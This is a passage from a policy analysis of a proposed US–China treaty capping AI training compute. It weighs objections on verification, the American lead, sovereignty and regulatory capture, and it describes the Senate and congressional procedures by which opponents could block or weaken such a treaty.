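| The science is too unsettled | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

### Rivals would cheat and inspectors would miss it

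McBride and Thierer say that states cheat on their commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. They argue that inspectors could police nuclear weapons because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI model is expensive too, but the cost is falling, and checking a model would require access to data and code that its owners would be unlikely to give. They point out that companies refused to give the first AI safety institutes early access to their models, and that China would not sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. The point about companies is out of date, since six large American ones have now agreed to hire outside auditors.

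A treaty can avoid part of this problem by counting chips instead of judging models. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work into three jobs: watching declared data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are feasible. If monitoring at a declared site fails, inspectors can have the whole building's power cut. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the memory those chips need.

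Rivals have accepted close inspection before. According to AMC Insights (2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Finding hidden chips is the hard part. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Satellites can usually spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit), because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. Smaller data centres start to look like hospitals or supermarkets. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images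 and missed every one below. If a state hides its chips deliberately, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s use about as much power as twenty American homes, around the clock. Someone could still hide them behind the meter of a large factory, so Parshall estimates how many random inspections the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding part of a secret training run within two years. On assumptions that favour the evader, a 10^25 FLOP run would require about 40,000 inspections a year, a 10^26 run about 6,700 and a 10^27 run about 800. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The federal workplace-safety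 agency already carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

These estimates assume that the meter readings are accurate. They suggest that each government could police its own companies, but they are little help in judging whether it could catch the other government, which controls its own grid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest draft of a compute limit, allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. Inspectors making 20 random visits a year would have about a 2% chance over two years of finding a 10^26 run spread across 131 of the 235,000 American sites where it could be hidden. In practice they would act on tips, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. But each inspection needs the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and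 China, so China could block an inspection of its own territory.

The Pentagon's worry that inspectors would learn secrets is an old one. An article in War on the Rocks cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. The article adds that states have less reason for restraint in an AI race, which might give the winner a lasting monopoly, than they had under the nuclear balance. Parshall's deterrence formula illustrates the inspection problem by showing how likely detection must be to deter cheating. A rational state cheats if its chance of getting caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50% chance of detection deters cheating, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%.

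McBride and Thierer are probably wrong that nobody could monitor compliance today, at least for the largest training runs, but they may be right later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research showing that developers can spread large training runs across sites with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between them, and warns that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade. If so, a treaty agreed soon would be easier to verify than one agreed later, but verifying it would still get harder over time.

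### A worked example of a hidden training run

Suppose the United States and China adopt the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, 10^24 FLOP, and one of them cheats. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The cheat hides 10,000, 100,000 or a million H100s before the treaty begins and adds none later.
- The chips run without a break for 740 days, which Parshall treats as the longest run worth starting under such a treaty, at 40% of their rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second.
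- Splitting the work between sites costs nothing, and nobody informs on the project.
- Both countries keep their existing models, and the best of these took 10^27 FLOP to train. This is a guess, since developers rarely publish the figure.
- Without a treaty, progress would have continued at the rates Parshall gives for today. Each year, chips improve 1.37 times for the money, algorithms become 3 times as efficient and spending grows 3.5 times, which together multiply effective computing power by about 14.

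| Hidden H100s | Power, with cooling | FLOP in 740 days | Multiple of the limit | Advantage over the best existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 megawatts | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | None, since it uses half the compute |
| 100,000 | 160 megawatts | 5 × 10^27 | 5,000 | Five times the compute, or about 7 months of progress |
| 1,000,000 | 1,600 megawatts | 5 × 10^28 | 50,000 | Fifty times the compute, or about 18 months of progress |

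Even the smallest cluster would pass the limit in about 35 hours, but after two years it would not have produced a better model than the ones both countries already had. The million-chip case is nearly impossible, because one state would need to hold almost every missing chip and hide a power supply larger than most nuclear reactors provide. The middle case is the worrying one, because its seven-month lead would be about as large as the lead Finke assumes the United States now has over China.

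Secret research could change these results more than extra chips would. If the cheat spent the first year improving its algorithms and the second training on 10,000 chips, a threefold improvement would still leave it slightly behind the best existing model. A sixtyfold improvement, the top of the range Barnett cites, would put it fifteen times ahead in effective compute. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training partly for this reason. The example also leaves out what the cheat might do with its model. If the model could automate AI research, a seven-month lead might grow quickly.

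An exit clause gives the honest state a way to respond to cheating. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place under supervision, so a state that left the treaty could use them again. With a million registered H100s, it could repeat the 100,000-chip run in 74 days. If it first had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends, it would catch up a little over six months after discovering the violation. This works fairly well against slow cheating, but it fails if the cheat needs only one powerful model to gain a permanent advantage, or if nobody discovers the project in time.

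Exit clauses can also cause disputes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it explains what extraordinary events forced it to leave, and the UN still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal. A state that was merely losing interest in an AI treaty could accuse the other side of cheating as an excuse to leave.

Negotiators could reduce the risk further by making duties conditional. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full limits in stages, so each side could check the other's chip count before giving up anything important. Governments can also test verification methods before they negotiate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to do this, and rates on-site inspections and surprise requests to send back a chip above video inspections.

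### Limits would surrender the American lead

McBride and Thierer argue that other countries would use the limits to catch up with or even overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also warned about China when he opposed a moratorium on AI development in September 2026 (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, concede that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

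The best reply is that the American lead is not lasting anyway. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that a country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead makes a permanent sacrifice for an advantage that lasts months. But Abiri was writing about domestic deregulation, and his figures don't show that a short lead is worthless. A lead of a few months could decide the outcome if the first country to automate AI research wins everything.

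A country with a seven-month lead can also delay for at most seven months to work on safety before its rival catches up. If making a dangerous system safe takes longer than that, the lead is too short, but an agreement with the rival might provide enough time. This is the strongest reason for an American who cares about the lead to consider a treaty anyway, and its strength depends on how hard the safety problem is.

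A compute limit would reduce the American lead in existing models more slowly than opponents suggest. On the assumptions of the worked example, algorithms would have to improve a thousandfold before a legal 10^24 run could match a model trained with 10^27. That would take about six years at Barnett's slowest rate of progress and under two at the fastest. But an equal limit on each training run would immediately make most of the American advantage in chips useless for training. Epoch AI attributes only about 1.1 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to China.

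So the argument is right about a one-sided pause and partly right about a mutual limit. It is weak against a testing treaty, which would let American companies keep building larger models as long as the models passed the same tests as Chinese ones. Some conservatives think a deal is worth seeking. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner urged Trump to negotiate a strong agreement with Xi to end "reckless competition".

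### An international body would override American law and speech

McBride and Thierer fear that foreign governments would press the United States to give up some First Amendment protections in the name of safety. They reason that limiting what AI systems can do may also limit what people can say and learn with them. The administration's rejection of global governance draws on similar worries. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) identifies European fines on American technology companies, which Trump has called "a form of taxation", as one source of the hostility. Kraus also quotes Senator Ted Cruz accusing an AI policy non-profit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship".

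A treaty cannot override the Constitution, and the drafts give foreigners less power than the sovereignty objection implies. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China are the first members of the governing council, and the council needs consensus to order an inspection or raise the number allowed. A foreign majority therefore could not impose either on the United States, but China would have the same veto. Changes that better protect American sovereignty would also make China harder to inspect, and vice versa, so answering one objection strengthens the other.

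The objection is much stronger against limits on research. Scher and colleagues would ban work that advances general AI capabilities and have each country track its own researchers in related fields. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the banned work and place auditors inside selected organisations. A law that forbids someone to develop and publish an algorithm comes much closer to restricting speech than a law that requires chips to be counted. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these restrictions too, but think the limit on computing power would fail without them.

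Supporters of a compute limit therefore face an awkward choice, because the restrictions that would keep it effective also give opponents their best constitutional argument. A testing treaty mostly avoids this problem because researchers could still work on what they liked, but a government that blocked a model's release might face a similar complaint.

### The rules would entrench the largest firms

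Sacks complains that the leading companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies take control of the rules meant to restrain them. When Amodei asked in September for a slowdown, Sacks replied "go ahead, you guys are the frontier", according to Saunders. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of requiring official approval.

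In October Sacks made a more specific criticism of a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and he warned in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The arithmetic supports his warning. At the chip speed in the worked example, a 10^25 run takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $7 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could pay that now, and the cost would fall by about a quarter each year if chips kept improving at the rate Parshall gives.

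Several treaty proposals use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Two of them, listed by Koopmanschap and Barten, would require a licence above that level and ban training above 10^27. Negotiators could protect start-ups by raising the licensing threshold over time, but models below it would become more dangerous as algorithms improved. They could also keep the threshold low and either charge small companies less for testing or have the government do the tests. Start-ups would still have to wait for the tests, and the delay may hurt them more than the fee.

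People who want regulation share some of Sacks's suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump foolish for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) included a line accusing the companies of seeking an antitrust exemption so they could "form a cartel".

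Sacks's own remedy has a serious gap. Permission to slow down is of little use to a laboratory whose rivals keep going. Liability might discourage ordinary carelessness, but it applies only after the harm has happened. An American court would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

The capture argument is strongest against a testing treaty, because large companies can afford the tests and would help write them. It is weaker against a compute limit, because the companies with the most chips would lose the most, though the limit might protect their existing models from competition. It hardly applies to a prohibition, which would stop the leading companies from doing what their investors funded them to do. None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still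 be a good rule, so senators would need to judge the threshold and the tests on their merits.

### The science is too unsettled to fix in a treaty

McBride and Thierer cite research showing that people within the same country disagree about what an "aligned" model looks like, and ask how countries with different values could ever agree. This objection to a testing treaty has no good answer yet. Countries would have to agree on which test results are unacceptable, and current tests cannot certify that a model is safe. Negotiators could limit the tests to whether a model helps people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. That would avoid the most disputed values, but it would not address the harder problem of whether a model only appears to behave well.

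A compute limit requires only a maximum number of operations, not a definition of safety, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose outright bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Because supporters of a limit disagree by a factor of a thousand, opponents can fairly say that the science does not settle where to set it.

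Barnett accepts much of this uncertainty but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants governments to prepare before they lose the ability to restrain AI, since researchers may not recognise that point when it comes. His main reason is that governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too strict, but can hardly recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. This is a good argument for tracking chips now, which would cost relatively little. It is a weaker argument for stopping training, because a long halt would delay medicines and other benefits, and the people who missed them could not be compensated later for the lost years.

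The opponents' confidence that the danger is small has become harder to defend. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. By August 2026, even an administration that dislikes AI regulation was checking new models for biological risks. Yet in September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Treaty drafters could also plan for the science to change. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed set conditions for ending the whole agreement, so an AI treaty would need something new. Finke considers having a council of experts decide when it is safe to relax the limits, but notes that governments might disagree with the council and that companies would try to pass its tests without meeting their purpose. A fixed expiry date is simpler. A senator who doubted the science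 could vote for a five-year limit more easily than for Scher and colleagues' halt, which might last decades. But if developers expected the limit to lapse, they could spend its final year preparing for much larger training runs.

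## How could opponents stop a treaty in Washington?

Suppose a future president agrees with China on a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, registers AI chips and opens large data centres to inspectors. Opponents would need 34 senators to defeat it in the final vote, but at some other stages a single official or committee chair could stop it without a vote.

| Stage | Who decides | Opponents' tool | Votes opponents need | Opponents best placed to use it |
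|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency review | The president, on the agencies' advice | Demands that China will refuse | None | Pentagon and Commerce officials |
| Drafting | American negotiators | Exemptions | None | Chip and cloud companies |
| Committee | Foreign Relations chair | No hearing | None | The chair |
| Scheduling | Majority leader | No floor time | None | The leader, or a senator who refuses to let the treaty pass quickly |
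| Conditions | Full Senate | A reservation that disables the treaty | 51 | Senators who say they support the treaty's aims |
| Final vote | Full Senate | Voting no | 34 | Defence hawks |
| Defence and spending bills | Both houses and the president | A ban on spending | A majority of each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees |
| Implementing legislation | Both houses and the president | Delay or weak terms | 41 senators or a House majority | House leaders and trade associations |

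### Before signature

The Circular 175 review gives other agencies their first chance to object. The State Department circulates a request for authority to negotiate, and affected agencies comment on it. None of them has a veto, but a cabinet secretary can take a dispute to the president, who knows that senators may later ask the Pentagon what it advised. An agency that wanted to stop the treaty without opposing it openly could insist on terms that China would refuse, such as inspections of Chinese military sites without equal access to American ones.

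The Commerce Department would probably run the chip registry, and it is the agency closest to the companies. Its current secretary, Howard Lutnick, is already on record against new regulatory bodies specific to AI, and a treaty organisation would be one. According to Forkast, he and Michael Kratsios co-hosted the September 2026 meeting at which all the G20 members endorsed principles advising against such bodies. The principles are not binding, and the president in this example could appoint a different secretary, but officials who disliked the treaty could cite the principles as existing American policy.

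Companies would try to influence the text while it was still secret. In trade talks, they have had a legal way to do this since 1974, through committees of industry advisers with security clearances who comment on American negotiating positions. Arms-control talks have no equivalent, so the president could choose whom to consult. Negotiators would still need engineers to tell them which methods of checking chips work, and many of those engineers work for companies that would lose sales. Congress already shares drafts with companies. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that AI laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on the unpublished text of a safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Early access to a treaty's text would therefore not help only its opponents.

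An exemption is the most valuable thing a company could get from this access. One that let developers finish training runs already under way would sound fair, but if negotiators announced it early, every developer would start its largest possible run before the deadline.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The United States has already negotiated wide latitude in how one AI treaty applies to private companies. It took part as an observer in talks on the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported in January 2024 that the American delegation wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to extend it to companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies by default. A year earlier, Euractiv had reported that campaign groups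 were excluded from the drafting sessions at the Americans' request, because the Americans did not want to reveal their negotiating position.

The final text was a compromise that gave the Americans much of what they wanted. Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the convention's principles. Governments must also address the risks from other companies, but each can either apply the principles to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and can change its choice later. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

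The pressure came from the Biden administration, which was friendlier to AI regulation than its successor. Reports at the time attributed it to the government and named no company behind it. American AI developers benefited, but the administration had its own reason, because Congress had passed no general AI law that would have let it keep a promise to bind private firms. The episode is therefore good evidence that American negotiators protect their freedom to decide how to treat private companies, but weak evidence of corporate lobbying.

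The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Trump has not sent it either, so opponents have not had to campaign against ratification there.

Giving governments a similar choice of measures would ruin a compute-limit treaty. A government can protect human rights in several ways, but private companies do nearly all the large training runs, so a cap would limit little if each government could decide how far it applied to them. In a compute treaty, negotiators would have to refuse the kind of flexibility they sought in the European one.

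### The committee, resolutions and letters

The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee can stop a treaty by doing nothing. The full Senate could vote to take the treaty away from the committee, but senators rarely do that to a chair. Democrats will choose the chair from January 2027, but their choice may not be friendly to a treaty. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, is leaving the Senate, and the next in seniority is Chris Coons, who introduced the resolution on American dominance in AI.

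A chair who opposes the treaty but still holds hearings could try to sway undecided senators by filling the panels with retired officers who distrust China and engineers who doubt that chip tracking works. A chair who supports it could not exclude such witnesses entirely, because Senate rules let the minority party call its own witnesses for at least one day. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees could also hold their own hearings. Opponents could even quote the treaty's supporters, since Scher and colleagues write that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

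Nvidia would probably do better to let others testify against the treaty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang at the December hearings on diverted chips, and that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". A retired general could oppose the treaty without having to answer questions about smuggling.

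Opponents could also act before the treaty reached the committee, by seeking a resolution to tell negotiators what the Senate would reject. The best-known example is the Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997, which the Senate passed 95 to 0 before negotiators had finished the Kyoto climate protocol. Such a resolution has no legal force and needs only a simple majority, although its opponents could filibuster it. Senators Tom Cotton and Jim Banks would be natural authors of one on AI. They might propose that the United States accept no cap that lets China catch up, which many senators would find hard to vote against. Some of the language could come from the existing dominance resolution, but that lapses with this Congress in January, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

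A letter is easier to organise because it needs no committee and no floor time. If 34 senators sign a promise to vote against the treaty, it will fail as long as they keep the promise. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition to the Law of the Sea convention, enough to defeat it. If Republicans held 49 seats, the organisers would need about 70% of Republican senators to sign, or fewer if some Democrats did. Banks's letter rejecting a "grand bargain" with China came from one senator and went to officials, so it falls far short of a pledge by 34 senators to vote against a treaty.

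Senators can also write directly to the other country's government. In 2015 Cotton organised an open letter in which 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". Even if it persuaded no undecided senators, a similar letter to Beijing could make China less willing to open its data centres in return for American promises that might not last.

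### Floor time and the AI Emergency Button Act

The majority leader decides whether and when a treaty gets a vote. A contested treaty can take more than a week of debate, time the leader could otherwise use to confirm judges or pass spending bills. Even a leader who supports the treaty may refuse to schedule a vote that looks lost, because a defeat would embarrass the president and force senators from closely divided states to take a position on a treaty that would fail anyway. A letter opposing the treaty from 34 senators, enough to defeat it, could therefore prevent a vote.

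The Senate saves time by approving uncontroversial business by unanimous consent, but a single senator can prevent this by objecting. Rand Paul of Kentucky did so for years with several tax treaties because he thought they gave foreign governments too much access to Americans' financial records. One of them, an agreement with Switzerland signed in 2009, got a vote in 2019 and passed 95 to 2. Paul never had close to the 34 votes needed to defeat it, but his objection delayed it because the majority leader was unwilling to spend floor time on it.

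Paul used the same power against an AI bill on 16 September 2026, after Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control, not the government. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Kennedy had not known whether anyone would object, and that he thought a wider AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably afterwards too.

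Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad requirement. He feared the bill would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis, as Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. The next day, Paul said it "would be crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

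None of these reports mentions a company asking Paul to object, and his objection fits his long record of distrusting regulation. His objection also doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Kennedy's remark to Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything is better evidence of Republican opinion, though he was a sponsor having trouble finding support. Paul's complaints about breadth and haste would be weaker against a treaty that covered only the largest training runs and had gone through months of hearings. But his offer of a study committee would work just as well against a treaty, and it would let hesitant senators delay without opposing safety.

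Kennedy's bill is separate from the House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office says the House bill would also require companies to report incidents and keep records of failures.

### Reservations that would disable the treaty

If the treaty reaches the Senate floor, opponents can try to change it before they try to defeat it. Attaching a condition would take 51 votes, so 34 opponents could not do it alone. Conditions that sound like ordinary caution would work best.

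For example, a senator might propose that the president certify every year, with high confidence, that China has no hidden cluster larger than 10,000 H100s. Few senators would want to explain a vote against that. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site of that size or larger, so an honest president might never be able to certify this. A reservation excluding classified American data centres could be just as damaging, because China would probably claim the same exclusion.

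Negotiators can write a treaty that forbids reservations. The Council of Europe's convention allows only one, for federal states that need to protect the division of powers between central and local government. Such limits would only partly help, because the Senate can still make its approval conditional on something the president must do at home, like the yearly certificate, without changing the treaty's text.

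A disabling condition would appeal most to a senator who wants credit for supporting AI safety but does not want the cap. A developer that had publicly asked for international standards would also find it easier to lobby for a condition such as "stronger verification" than to ask senators to vote no, though some developers would sincerely want it. Supporters would often be unable to establish the motive behind a condition, so they would have to judge whether it was workable.

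### Defence bills and bans on spending

Congress could still prevent the government from carrying out a treaty that the Senate had approved. It funds agencies through annual spending bills, which can include short clauses that bar an agency from spending money on a particular task. Members of Congress used such clauses against the Kyoto Protocol even though no president had sent it to the Senate. To block a compute limit, Congress could bar the Commerce Department from spending money on a chip registry or on visits by foreign inspectors.

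The closest existing example is a spending restriction that Congress has placed since 2011 on bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office, which Kratsios now leads. The science office hosted Chinese officials that year anyway, spending about $3,500. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the science office had broken the law, but the Justice Department had advised that Congress could not use its control of money to stop the president's chosen officials from conducting diplomacy. So a spending ban might not stop treaty negotiations. A ban on funding a domestic registry would have a much stronger legal basis, since Congress plainly decides which domestic programmes to fund.

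A spending ban has to pass both houses, and supporters usually need 60 senators to end debate on the bill that contains it. The president could veto the bill, but that would block money for several departments and might shut them down. The members best placed to propose a ban sit on the Appropriations subcommittees that fund the Commerce Department. Congress would have to renew the ban each year, but it has kept the restriction on the science office in place since 2011, so renewal is not necessarily difficult.

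Opponents could use the annual defence bill in a similar way. Congress has passed one for more than sixty years in a row, and in December 2025 it used the bill to set rules on military and intelligence AI, including what Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* called "some very limited guardrails". Members of the Armed Services committees could add a clause forbidding foreign inspectors to enter any data centre that does classified work, which would remove many of the largest cloud companies' sites from the treaty. When a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts generally apply the more recent one, so companies could rely on the clause in those courts even if it put the United States in breach of the treaty.

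Opponents can fail even when they work through a must-pass bill. Nvidia could not keep this year's chip measures out of the House's final defence bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of a treaty would probably prefer an obscure clause about inspectors, because it would attract less attention than the moratorium did.

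### The law that would enforce the treaty

Opponents in the House could delay ratification if the Senate required implementing legislation first. The Senate did this with the Genocide Convention, which it approved in February 1986 on the condition that Congress first pass a law to carry it out. The United States did not complete ratification until November 1988. A delay that long for a compute-limit treaty would leave time for several new generations of models.

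Members of Congress have already drafted bills that could serve as models for the implementing legislation. None of the four main bills has become law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Sponsors would have to introduce them again in the new Congress. The last column of the table shows how well each bill would enforce a cap agreed with China, although none was written for that purpose.

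| Bill | Sponsors | Main powers | Problem as a law to enforce a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Evaluations by independent organisations, and power to block dangerous models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A developer could exceed a training cap before seeking approval |
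| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on the pace of development | Most measures start only after 18 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | The pause ends when an American regulator is ready, whatever China does |

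The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a compute-limit treaty would need. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of those inputs. An opponent in committee could therefore remove much of the bill's value for the treaty by deleting a few words, and still vote for the rest.

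Delaying when a treaty's duties take effect would be less visible. The SAFE AI Act has an 18-month wait, though in an emergency the commerce secretary could order companies to halt almost at once. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) says the bill's July 2026 version gave a new Commerce official "narrow" rulemaking authority and 180 days for each of three sets of rules. Such periods are reasonable for a regulator that has to hire staff and consult companies. But if American duties began 18 months after ratification, China would want to wait as long, and either country could use the time to complete very large training runs.

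Congress can also narrow inspections. The law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and stops inspectors from taking samples out of the country. An AI law with similar terms might let a company keep its records on the premises and appeal to the president whenever inspectors asked to see a sensitive cluster.

Some developers that support regulation might help to weaken the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. This is one critic's reading, and in his November plan Amodei asks for stronger powers than Hashim found in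 the draft. Even so, members of Congress who wanted a weak law could cite a draft from the company best known for its concern about safety.

Supporters of strong rules use the same channels. Americans for Responsible Innovation joined groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in a September letter to Senate leaders. The groups asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

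That last request would make it harder to win the industry's support. The Computer and Communications Industry Association still wants a single national set of AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act offered something close, a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led it with Trahan. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. All three of the December bills now leave such laws in place. The SAFE AI Act still has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, who praised it for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan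 AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If treaty supporters offered to preempt state laws in return for companies accepting a cap, they could lose her support and that of the groups behind the September letter.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the four whose published summary deals directly with foreign policy. Sanders and Casar say the act would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. This would help a president who already wanted a treaty, because agencies could no longer say that Congress had given no direction. It would do little to persuade an unwilling president, and it would not approve a future treaty in advance.

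Opponents could more easily attack the bill's other terms. It would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty". Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might cover models already on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported when the bill was announced that its level of support was unclear. Opponents of a much milder treaty would gain by persuading senators that the treaty was a first step towards this bill.

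### If the president needs only majorities

A president who could not find 67 senators to support a treaty might ask both houses to approve the agreement as a law. In a full Senate, 41 senators could then block it by refusing to end debate. That is seven more than the 34 needed to block a treaty, but opponents could also try to defeat the agreement in the House.

The speaker and the committee chairs would become much more important. With every member present, 218 representatives can defeat a bill, but a speaker can usually stop one without a vote by keeping it off the floor. A majority of the House can force a vote by signing a petition, though members of the speaker's party are often reluctant to sign. An AI agreement could also go to several House committees at once, including those for foreign affairs, commerce, science and the armed forces, and trade associations could ask each one for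 changes.

A treaty would need more than committee approval. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Thune, the Senate majority leader, co-wrote a draft bill with Klobuchar and Cruz, and in September people following it told Gold it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. By December, Hashim and colleagues did not count it among the three serious frontier AI bills. Elections took up much of the autumn, so this is a poor guide to how the next Congress will treat AI, but it does suggest that even an agreement with support from both parties would have difficulty getting floor time.

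Opponents could also object if the president avoided the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Senators guard their power over treaties, and some who liked the agreement might vote against it for this reason. The objection would be stronger against a cap that covered the armed forces than against one limited to commercial training, which Congress could regulate by ordinary law.

Congress has sometimes promised in advance to vote on trade agreements by a deadline, without amendments or a filibuster. The last law of that kind lapsed in 2021. A similar law for AI would let 51 senators approve the compute limit, but passing the law would normally take 60, so opponents would have good reason to fight it before negotiators started drafting the agreement.

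## What have AI lobbying and election money achieved so far?

Opponents can use these procedures only if enough legislators will cooperate, and since 2025 AI companies and investors have spent heavily to influence Congress. Their lobbyists have helped delay or soften several chip measures. Their election money has achieved less. Congress has not passed the national AI law that the largest donors want, and five of the six candidates whom AI groups supported in close Senate races lost in November 2026.

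### Three routes for money

The oldest route is registered lobbying, in which a company pays people to argue its case to legislators and officials. Every quarter it must disclose how much it spent, which subjects it lobbied on, and which parts of government its lobbyists contacted, but not what they asked for.

Super PACs can spend without limit on elections, but they must name their donors and may not plan their spending with candidates.

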